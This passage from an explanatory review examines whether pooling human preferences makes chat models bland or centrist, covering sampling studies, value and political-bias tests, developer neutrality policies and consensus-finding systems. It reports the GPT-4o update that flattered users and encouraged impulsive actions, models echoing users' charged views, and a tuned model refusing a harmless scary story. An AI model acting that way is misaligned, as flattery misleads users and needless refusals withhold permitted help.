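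Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper, keeping the same similarity figures but using more careful wording than in the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. In one caption, they now refer to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" instead of two primary clusters. In another, they now explain that the comparison with unrelated requests is only a guide to the scale, not a baseline for answers to the same request. They originally called for solutions at the training level, but now describe changes to sampling and prompting as an important part of the solution and training as another.

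Neither paper identifies which stage of training is responsible. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and plan to test base models in later work. A favourite like the river metaphor could come from web text, from typicality bias or from amplifying a majority's taste. It is hard to see as a compromise, because it isn't a midpoint between alternatives such as the thief and the weaver.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

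Language models can give narrow answers even to questions on which nobody has a view, and disagreement can't explain those answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. They also asked it to output A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it output A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it output B every time, so the percentages affected its choice, but it always gave the more likely option instead of varying its answers as instructed.

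To choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a language model only has to assign them those probabilities, because its reply is already sampled at random. GPT-4o's probabilities were far more lopsided. On some of the tests, the log-probabilities of its top two options differed by more than 14 nats. Flattening such a gap to a 70–30 split would take a sampling temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

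Jang and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from the requested distribution, as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. For example, always answering A when the request was for a 70–30 split gives an error of 0.30. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, got worse at every stage. Its average error was 0.24 as a base model, 0.32 after supervised tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Its DPO pairs also relied on a language model as judge. Mistral 7B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after supervised tuning, with no RLHF stage. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase in a Qwen model.

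The researchers also applied different amounts of the weight change that supervised tuning had made to OLMo 2. The error rose with the amount, and at 125% it was larger than in the released model. This is stronger evidence that tuning causes the failure than a comparison of two finished models would be, although the base models were also inaccurate.

The tuned models could still describe the distributions they failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities in a single reply, or to list a set of example draws, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The same was true of public opinion, to a lesser degree. The team had GPT-4o answer each of 100 questions from American surveys as 100 different people, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey results, compared with 0.22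 when the team asked once for the percentages, with no invented people. In a smaller test that repeated the same person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. A real individual might be that consistent, but many people who share the same six traits disagree with each other.

The model had therefore retained information about minority opinions. It could estimate roughly how many Americans held them, but it almost never gave them as an answer. Even on the 25 questions where its estimates were least accurate, they were closer to the survey results than its pooled answers were, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49.

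## Whether chat models answer from the middle

If pooling preferences favours answers that everyone can accept, chat models' answers should mostly fall near the centre of public opinion. Testing this requires placing people and models on the same scale, which measures of variety can't do.

### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking who the Normans were, what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, and how to talk to one's mother. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 requests, participants picked a favourite from four short answers generated by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer,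 and the researchers selected the other three by hand so that two represented opposite values and one was balanced.

For 70% of the requests, the values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, openness to social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, a say in decisions). Traditional and survival answers scored 0, balanced answers 0.5, and secular-rational and self-expression answers 1. A person's position on each scale was their average score. In all five countries, most people were near the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants around it.

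The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one that people had seen and decided which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values.

The models were therefore much more alike than the people were, but they were not moderate. If tuning had settled on the compromise answer, their scores would have clustered near the midpoint, as people's did. Sampling at a higher temperature did not reliably widen the range of values.

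The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. When the researchers asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English answer praised civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer emphasised free access, accuracy and saving time. The lean could come from English web text or from tuning done mostly in English, and the survey results don't show which.

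### How far from the centre

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of people's preferences. To get this figure, they took the models' lowest score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The rule has no upper limit, so a person far more secular than any model still counts as a match.

The figure is also sensitive to chance. Each American saw about 14 requests on the two scales, and the main analysis excluded the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, leaving roughly three counted choices per person on each scale. If people had picked at random among the other three answers, only 26% would have landed exactly on the midpoint of a given scale, and 40% would have been at or above the midpoint on both. So some of the spread in people's scores is noise. If the lowest model scores were near the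 midpoint, a public choosing at random would have produced almost the same match rate.

It's also unclear how far the models are from the centre, because their scores measure how consistently they lean and not how strongly. GPT-4o had to pick the more secular of two answers and recorded a tie only when its confidence was exactly equal in both orders of presentation. A person who chose the balanced answer every time would score 0.5, but a model whose answers were all slightly more secular than the balanced one could score close to 1, the same as a model that dismissed religion at every opportunity.

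GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 84% of the time on the first scale and 88% to 91% on the second. Random errors would pull a model's score toward the midpoint, so they can't have created the lean, but bias in GPT-4o's judgments could have. GPT-4o's instructions linked survival values to an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, and few polite answers about wedding toasts or public speaking fit that description. The researchers also chose each request's value scale partly by whether it suited Llama's default answer, which may have made a lean easier to find.

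Two scales can't capture everything people value, and these requests were deliberately ordinary. The results are best read as strong evidence that the models lean the same way in everyday answers, though they give only weak evidence of how far they lean.

### An off-centre answer can win the vote

People picked Llama's default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues generally classed this answer as secular-rational or self-expressive. More people chose it than the balanced answer, so a developer who simply counted these choices would have trained a model toward an off-centre answer.

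People may have preferred the default answer for reasons other than its values. The researchers prompted Llama to make the other answers reflect particular values, which may have made those answers read less naturally. When the researchers also counted choices of the default answer, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular values. Many people in every country still leaned toward survival values.

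Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, as developers commonly do to collect preferences, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. The missing answers may affect which one wins, just as the middle answer on car-free streets lost once "against" was no longer an option. If raters rarely see a traditional answer, a balanced one can seldom gain from beating it and competes mainly with secular answers.

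The researchers tested how much the missing answers matter by having an AI judge pick the answer that better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. Models tuned on its choices among ordinary answers barely changed, even when the answers came from 21 models. The same tuning methods worked when the answers were sampled differently, as a later section explains. Disagreement among raters can't explain why the models barely changed at first, because the judge applied one value throughout.

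### Left of centre on most political tests

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that questionnaires and political orientation tests consistently find that models lean left. One study compared models' writing with the language of members of the US Congress and found it closer to the Democrats'. ChatGPT denies having any political views when asked directly.

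*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the Wahl-O-Mat, an online quiz that matches German voters with parties. Models with more parameters leaned further left, and the language of the questions changed the result. Aggregating preferences wouldn't obviously make the lean grow with model size. Larger models may instead copy their training text and examples more closely, but that is a guess.

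A score near the centre can also be misleading. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tests models on the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. The paper starts from the hypothesis that the smallest models often score near the centre because the questions' content barely affects their answers. A model that answered at random would look moderate, and so would one that mixed extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing answers.

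The same paper found that models told to answer as a centrist gave much the same answers as they did with no persona. Their normal answers may be moderate, or the models may give their default answers when asked to play a centrist, wherever those fall politically. The second reading fits better with the left lean in other tests, but this comparison can't show which is right.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where the middle is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody has defined political neutrality well, so political bias has no clear definition either. Expanding car-free streets with exemptions is a middle answer in the invented public, where half of people want to go further, but it would be radical in a city where nearly everyone drives. The German quiz measures distance from German parties, the comparison with Congress from American parties,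 and the value scales from an answer that a research team labelled balanced.

Asking users avoids some of this, because they supply their own idea of the middle. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, people rated both models and their answers. They preferred the more neutral answers but, judging in an American context, perceived a leftward slant in various models' answers.

The public would apparently approve of more neutral answers than chat models give, which counts against the idea that tuning simply produces what the public approves of. But the people who supply preference data are not a representative sample of the public, and they mostly disagree about length and formatting, so their votes may do little to push a model's politics in either direction.

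### Fair to both sides, or in between

Developers run their own tests, which mostly measure whether a model treats both sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposite sides, such as a request for help with Democratic healthcare policies and another for help with Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. To count as even-handed, a model had to help both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. The grader separately recorded whether an answer acknowledged opposing views, through caveats or expressions of uncertainty, and whether the model refused.

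| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model that wrote a fierce essay for each side on request would score very high on even-handedness without ever taking a middle position. The second column comes closer to measuring hedging, and it has little connection with the first. Gemini was the most even-handed model but one of the two that qualified their answers least. Llama acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok but was far less even-handed.

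Whether 46% is a lot of hedging depends on the request. Many requests asked for a one-sided text, such as a persuasive essay, which a counterargument can weaken, but others asked for an evaluation of the evidence, which should include the other side. Anthropic published only overall figures in its post, so readers can't tell from them how much of the hedging was unwanted. Refusals were rare, at 3% for Sonnet, 5% for Opus, close to zero for Grok and 9% for Llama, the highest of the six models.

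A Claude model graded its own company's models, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness ratings 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But in a check on 250 prompts, the two model graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Some graders can therefore rate a bland non-answer as even-handed.

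OpenAI also counts evasion as a form of bias. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: belittling the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

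The older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers written by OpenAI's staff scored above zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but that total includes replies on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

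When the models went wrong, they usually stated opinions, covered one side more fully or echoed the user's charged language. Unjustified refusals were rare. Charged prompts moved the answers furthest from neutrality, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The answers moved with the user, which wouldn't happen if the models always returned to the middle.

Both tests focus on American politics and short exchanges, and both companies have since released newer models. Neither test compared a model before and after preference tuning, so neither can show whether aggregating preferences made the answers more neutral.

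### Neutral by instruction

Chat models often decline to take sides on subjects such as abortion. Developers ask for this in written guidelines, which may explain it better than the aggregation of raters' preferences does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. On political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering opinions, as most professionals do with the public. Where there is no factual or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. It should usually make the best case for a particular view if asked. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

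In the same document, Anthropic calls noncommittal answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also rejects help that is "watered-down" or hedges everything. Claude may still keep an opinion to itself, but it is meant to decline openly rather than give a reply that only looks like an answer.

It may be hard to train a model to explain both sides of an issue clearly rather than give an empty answer. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A clear account of both sides would satisfy this, but so would a paragraph with no content. A reward for the trait alone would not favour either.

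OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask ChatGPT for a one-sided case for car-free streets, but ChatGPT shouldn't give one just because the user sounds like a cyclist. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* states that the aim on contested topics is to help people explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer. The Spec also includes directness among its style norms. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI last revised the Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to political neutrality.

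Both policies call for something close to Overton pluralism, which would register as a loss on a measure of variety, but neither calls for a position halfway between the two sides. Anthropic comes nearer to a middle answer when it discusses ethics in general. Where full neutrality isn't possible, it wants value judgments that a wide range of people "can feel reasonably comfortable with". This is a test of acceptability, much like the partial veto in a multiplicative pool, except that Anthropic chose it openly.

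These policies reach the models in several ways. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and to rank answers. The company also puts its rules on political even-handedness in the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, and says these can make a substantial difference to its answers. Raters do not vote on these instructions, so at least some of the neutrality does not come from pooling preferences. Anthropic also faces outside pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that the company publicised its neutrality just as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

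Pooled opinions can also influence policy, however. OpenAI gathered views on model behaviour from more than 1,000 people around the world and used them to revise the Spec. People often already agreed with the text. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Staff who weigh public opinion this way can see what they are trading off, whereas a reward model is only fitted to people's choices.

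Written policy probably explains much of the careful neutrality on well-known controversies, but it can't explain the left lean or the shared values in everyday answers, because neither company asks for those. None of these studies tested the effect of policy directly, which would mean tuning one model on the same raters' choices with and without the written rules and comparing its answers on contested questions.

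### Approval without compromise

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that gave users' votes more influence, and ChatGPT became much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. Before the launch, the update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought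 its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This was pooled approval on an enormous scale, but it didn't produce a bland compromise, perhaps because users were rating replies to their own messages. In ordinary preference data, people with different views judge the same answers to the same prompt, so one side can outvote the other or both can settle for an answer in between. When a message reveals the user's opinion, the model can tailor its reply to please that user.

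Suppose 60% of users support car-free streets, 40% oppose them, and everyone's wording makes their side obvious. Suppose also that users approve of answers that take their side, reject answers that take the other side, and accept a middle answer 80% of the time. A model that always supports car-free streets then gets 60% approval, one that always gives the middle answer gets 80%, and one that agrees with whoever is asking gets 100%. There is therefore less reason to compromise when messages reveal more about the user.

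Flattery is still consistent with the mathematics of pooling, for the same reason that familiar prose is. Supporters and opponents want opposite conclusions about the streets, but both like being told they are right, and averaging their preferences preserves this shared one. An experiment that sent the model one neutrally worded question many times would miss the flattery, because the answers differ between users rather than between repeats.

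OpenAI's explanation is tentative, and the company published no experiment that isolated the thumbs data from the other changes. A single rater could also reward agreement, so the episode doesn't show that disagreement among users caused the problem. It does show that a model can get high approval without giving moderate, inoffensive answers. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit all of its 500 million users.

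## Systems trained to find agreement

Some researchers have built systems to write or select statements that people with opposing views will endorse. Few chatbot developers aim for such middle answers, so if pooling preferences makes answers bland, these systems should show it most clearly. Their designers also choose the pooling rule openly, which makes its effects easier to trace. Each group normally ends up with one statement, so the relevant test is whether that statement includes anything somebody could have rejected, rather than how varied the outputs are.

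### Predicting who will approve

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked people in small UK groups to each write a short opinion on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, used the group's opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. A welfare function combined each candidate's scores into one number, and the group saw the candidate with the highest number.

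Unlike an ordinary reward model, which predicts what raters in general prefer, this one predicts each person's view separately, so their disagreement is still present when the welfare function combines the scores. The function comes from the same family of averages as Chan and colleagues' rules for combining policies, but it compares finished statements instead of mixing probabilities. Depending on one setting, it can be the ordinary average, the geometric average or the lowest score in the group.

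Suppose three residents have these invented scores for statements about car-free streets.

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Average | Geometric average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand them broadly | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Expand them with exemptions | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Streets should work for everyone | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

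Broad expansion has the highest average score, exemptions have the highest geometric average, and the platitude has the highest minimum score. A rule is more likely to select a platitude the more weight it gives to the least satisfied person, at least when nobody minds the platitude much.

The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared several and found that average agreement was similar under all of them, as was agreement from each group's strongest dissenter. They think statements chosen by the ordinary average already took both sides into account. The 16 candidates may also have been too alike for the choice of function to matter.

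The main results are for the ordinary average. Participants preferred its statements to those of a prompted Chinchilla that had not been fine-tuned more than 70% of the time. They also rated the best of its statements above the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, or about 60% on topics unlike those in the training data. The second comparison is fairly easy to win, because people wrote the opinions to state their own views, not to find agreement. Group members started on different sides in half of all rounds, which made agreement harder. In 41% of those rounds, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

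A model could do that with platitudes, so the researchers tested for this by leaving some people's opinions out of the input without telling them. This would have made no difference if the statements had been generic, but the people left out agreed with them less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Both groups rated the statements' quality about the same. The model was therefore using what particular people had written, although the difference is small enough that much of the statements' appeal may have been general.

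The paper prints one example that the researchers drew at random from those on divisive questions. One participant wanted some of the lower speed limits, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The third thought limits were mostly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools. The model wrote that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter in places such as school areas, and that people need more education about the effects of driving too fast. Its statement has some substance, since plenty of drivers oppose stricter enforcement. But it proposes no reduction, even though two of the three participants wanted at least some limits lowered and the third approved of lower limits near schools. The model seems to have missed a more definite position that all three might have accepted.

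Pooling also explains less of the system's success than its design suggests. Before any ranking, the researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. This raised agreement by 0.40 on their statistical scale compared with a prompted model. Ranking by predicted approval added only 0.12, so much of the gain may have come from better writing.

### The Habermas Machine

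DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with the system involving 5,734 people in the UK. The system still writes candidate statements and predicts each person's reaction, but it uses those predictions to rank the statements for each person and simulate an election. The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner in private, and the system writes revised versions for another vote.

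Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that rankings replaced scores because adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. But a ranking, like a rater's pick, leaves out how strongly anyone feels. They also report that the simulated election contributed more to people's approval than any other part of the system, so pooling seems to have mattered more here than in the earlier work.

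The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, each with one member acting as mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

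Raters who had taken no part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', which is some evidence against vagueness. So is a survey at the end of each round, because in two thirds of rounds participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Unlike a typical middle answer, these statements were apparently many people's favourite. But the comparison was not very demanding, because participants had only five minutes to write their original opinions and hadn't yet seen anyone else's.

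The researchers also tested whether the statements fell in the middle, using text embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. Nearly all the group statements (96%) fell within the range of their group's opinions. On average, the first statement was 29% of the way from the majority's opinions to the minority's, which matched the minority's average share of the group. The statement revised after criticism was 36% of the way. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. A multiplicative pool of two bell curves, weighted by the size of each camp, would also peak at 0.42.

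The Habermas Machine produces middle positions, and minority criticism moves them further from the majority. But a firm compromise, a fair account of both views and a vague paragraph could all have the same position on the scale used to measure this. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of where they disagree. Such statements would be closer to Overton pluralism than to a compromise. The scale is also rough, since the opinions' positions on it had a correlation of only 0.64 with how people rated the proposals.

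Participants moved on average towards the majority, even though the statements moved towards the minority. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group widened by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Empty statements seem unlikely to have caused that shift, although the analysis was exploratory. An exploratory comparison also found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the machine.

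Critics have mostly accepted these results and questioned the goal. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further objections, neither of which depends on the statements being vague. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

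The favourable result for minorities may not carry over to an ordinary chatbot asked to summarise a debate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. Those summaries involve no election and no round in which the minority can object.

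### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis, an online platform for large consultations, finds agreement without writing anything. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The Taiwanese government has used it to work out rules for Uber, among other things. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, the software sorts participants into two to five groups according to how they vote, then gives each statement $s$ a group-aware consensus score:

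$$C(s)=\prod_g \frac{1+A_g(s)}{2+N_g(s)} .$$

$A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed, and $N_g$ is the number who voted, including those who passed. Each fraction is the group's agreement rate with 1 added to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, so that a group that hasn't voted counts as 50% and a single vote can't push the rate to 0% or 100%.

Suppose there are two groups with many votes. One statement has 98% agreement in the first group and 45% in the second, and another has 69% in both. The first statement has the higher average (0.715 to 0.69) but the lower product (0.441 to 0.476). The groups count equally whatever their size, so these results would hold even if the first group had 90% of the voters. A simple head count would then favour the first statement by 93% to 69%.

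Taking the product creates a fairly mild veto effect. If the second group's support for the first statement rose from 45% to 50%, that statement would win by 0.49 to 0.476, even though half the group didn't agree with it. A rule based only on the lowest agreement rate would still reject it.

Polis only ranks statements that people have written, so unlike a pool of language models, it can't blend two positions or drift towards stock phrases. Vague statements have no automatic advantage, because a person who passes on a statement lowers its score as much as one who disagrees.

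*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement in a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Residents wanted a fibre option for the internet (214 to 7), officials to abstain from votes on projects they have connections to (509 to 23), and better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road (612 to 29). These statements are specific enough for a council to act on. But hardly anyone would oppose better traffic flow, so they are better evidence that agreement can be specific than that opponents can agree.

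Language models did much worse with the same material. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports an experiment in which an early version of Claude wrote new statements meant to win consensus in Bowling Green. One was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community", and another was that infrastructure could use continued improvement and investment. Connor argues that such statements create an illusion of consensus, because people could agree to them without agreeing to do anything.

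These are the blandest outputs from any of the systems described here, and pooling votes didn't directly produce them. Claude wrote them from its own summary of the discussion, which already left out the street names and internet companies, and no resident voted on the results. Summarising a summary with an instruction to please everyone was apparently enough to make the outputs bland.

Choosing statements one at a time has a different weakness. The chosen statements may not form a coherent position. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his organisation gave up on Polis after one trial because it couldn't see any connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus.

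### Rules that both groups accepted

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used the Polis score to choose principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Of the 1,127 statements they submitted, 275 passed moderation, and Polis sorted the voters into two groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list of principles. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% agreement in both groups, or with 95% in one and about 76% in the other.

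Some statements failed because few people liked them, including one that AI should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the groups disagreed, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both were dropped rather than combined into a compromise, so the public's constitution had no rule on whether individual or collective interests should come first.

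Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists 75 principles. Some are so vague that they are nearly useless, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". Others would change a model's behaviour, including ones about asking for clarification when a question is unclear, admitting flaws and adapting to people with disabilities. Anthropic's own 58 principles did not come from a public vote, and some of them are also vague, such as being as harmless and ethical as possible. In any case, there was little disagreement to aggregate, since on half of the public's statements the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was at least 75 percentage points.

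Huang and colleagues then trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their principles. A grader model chose which of two possible answers better fitted a principle, and training rewarded answers like the one it chose. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and maths, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

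On contested political questions, the public's model was probably blander than the other model. Its answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's answers were. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often, in line with the public's principles about impartiality.

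The public's model was less bland on questions with a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. The public's model also supported banning dogfighting, a topic the other model declined to discuss. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story about death, which the other model did tell, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the least scary response. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed. They do suggest that a rule people agree on can make a model's answers bolder or more timid, depending on the rule.

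The project also produced some blandness by accident. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that early versions of both models could respond to "hey" by apologising for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses. This happened because the developers had given too much weight to data about harmlessness. The public's votes didn't cause the problem, since it occurred with both sets of principles.

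### Telling support from substance

The hardest real-world test so far took place during the war that followed October 7th, 2023. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants wrote and voted on statements, first in separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then together. The researchers ranked the statements by their lowest agreement rate in any group, and also by a method from Community Notes, X's fact-checking feature, that estimates how much support a statement has after removing the effect of which side people are on. GPT-4 combined the highest-ranked statements into clearer ones, with instructions to keep participants' own words and phrases.

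The process ended with five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% agreement on every side. The statements included joint demands to the leaders and went beyond good wishes. But everyone involved was already working for peace, so we should not expect similar figures from the wider Israeli and Palestinian publics. The project was also a case study, without a comparison group to show how much the software contributed.

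Platitudes and hard-won demands can both win high approval, and newer systems have begun to assess quality separately from approval. *Agora* (2026), which uses AI personas to teach people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality independently of its support. Its rubric gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but should score poorly, and notes that a detailed proposal may score well but be unpopular.

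Designers also try to control vagueness through their instructions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a prompt for a GPT model to pick a statement that engages with the topic and avoids extreme or polarising framing. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instead uses a prompt for a strong opinion with "a single, clear stance" and a very high level of detail, with no lists of viewpoints. This second prompt is for summarising the views of one group within a larger population, whose members presumably have more in common, so the statement can be more specific. If the first prompt yields a milder statement than the second, the instructions may explain as much of the difference as the preferences do.

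Automatic measures of agreement can reintroduce blandness. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) judges a statement by how well it suits the least satisfied person. It gives a language model each person's opinion in turn and calculates the statement's perplexity, which is low when the wording is predictable to the model. The statement's score is the highest perplexity for any person, and lower is better.

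Suppose the words of a platitude have a typical probability of 0.5 whichever opinion the model is given. Its perplexity is then 1/0.5 = 2 for every opinion. A specific proposal might have a typical word probability of 0.6 given a supporter's opinion and 0.25 given an opponent's. Its worst perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4, so the platitude scores better. This would be true even if the opponent were willing to accept the proposal, because perplexity measures how predictable the words are from an opinion, and familiar phrases are usually predictable. The paper also has a language model judge the statements, which is a useful check, but asking people who hold the opinions would be a better one.

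## What political theory says is lost in a compromise

The designers of the Habermas Machine and similar systems count agreement as success. Political theorists have argued for much longer about what people give up to reach it. They had laws, treaties and public debate in mind, so their objections don't all apply equally well to a chatbot's answers.

### Opinions without advocates

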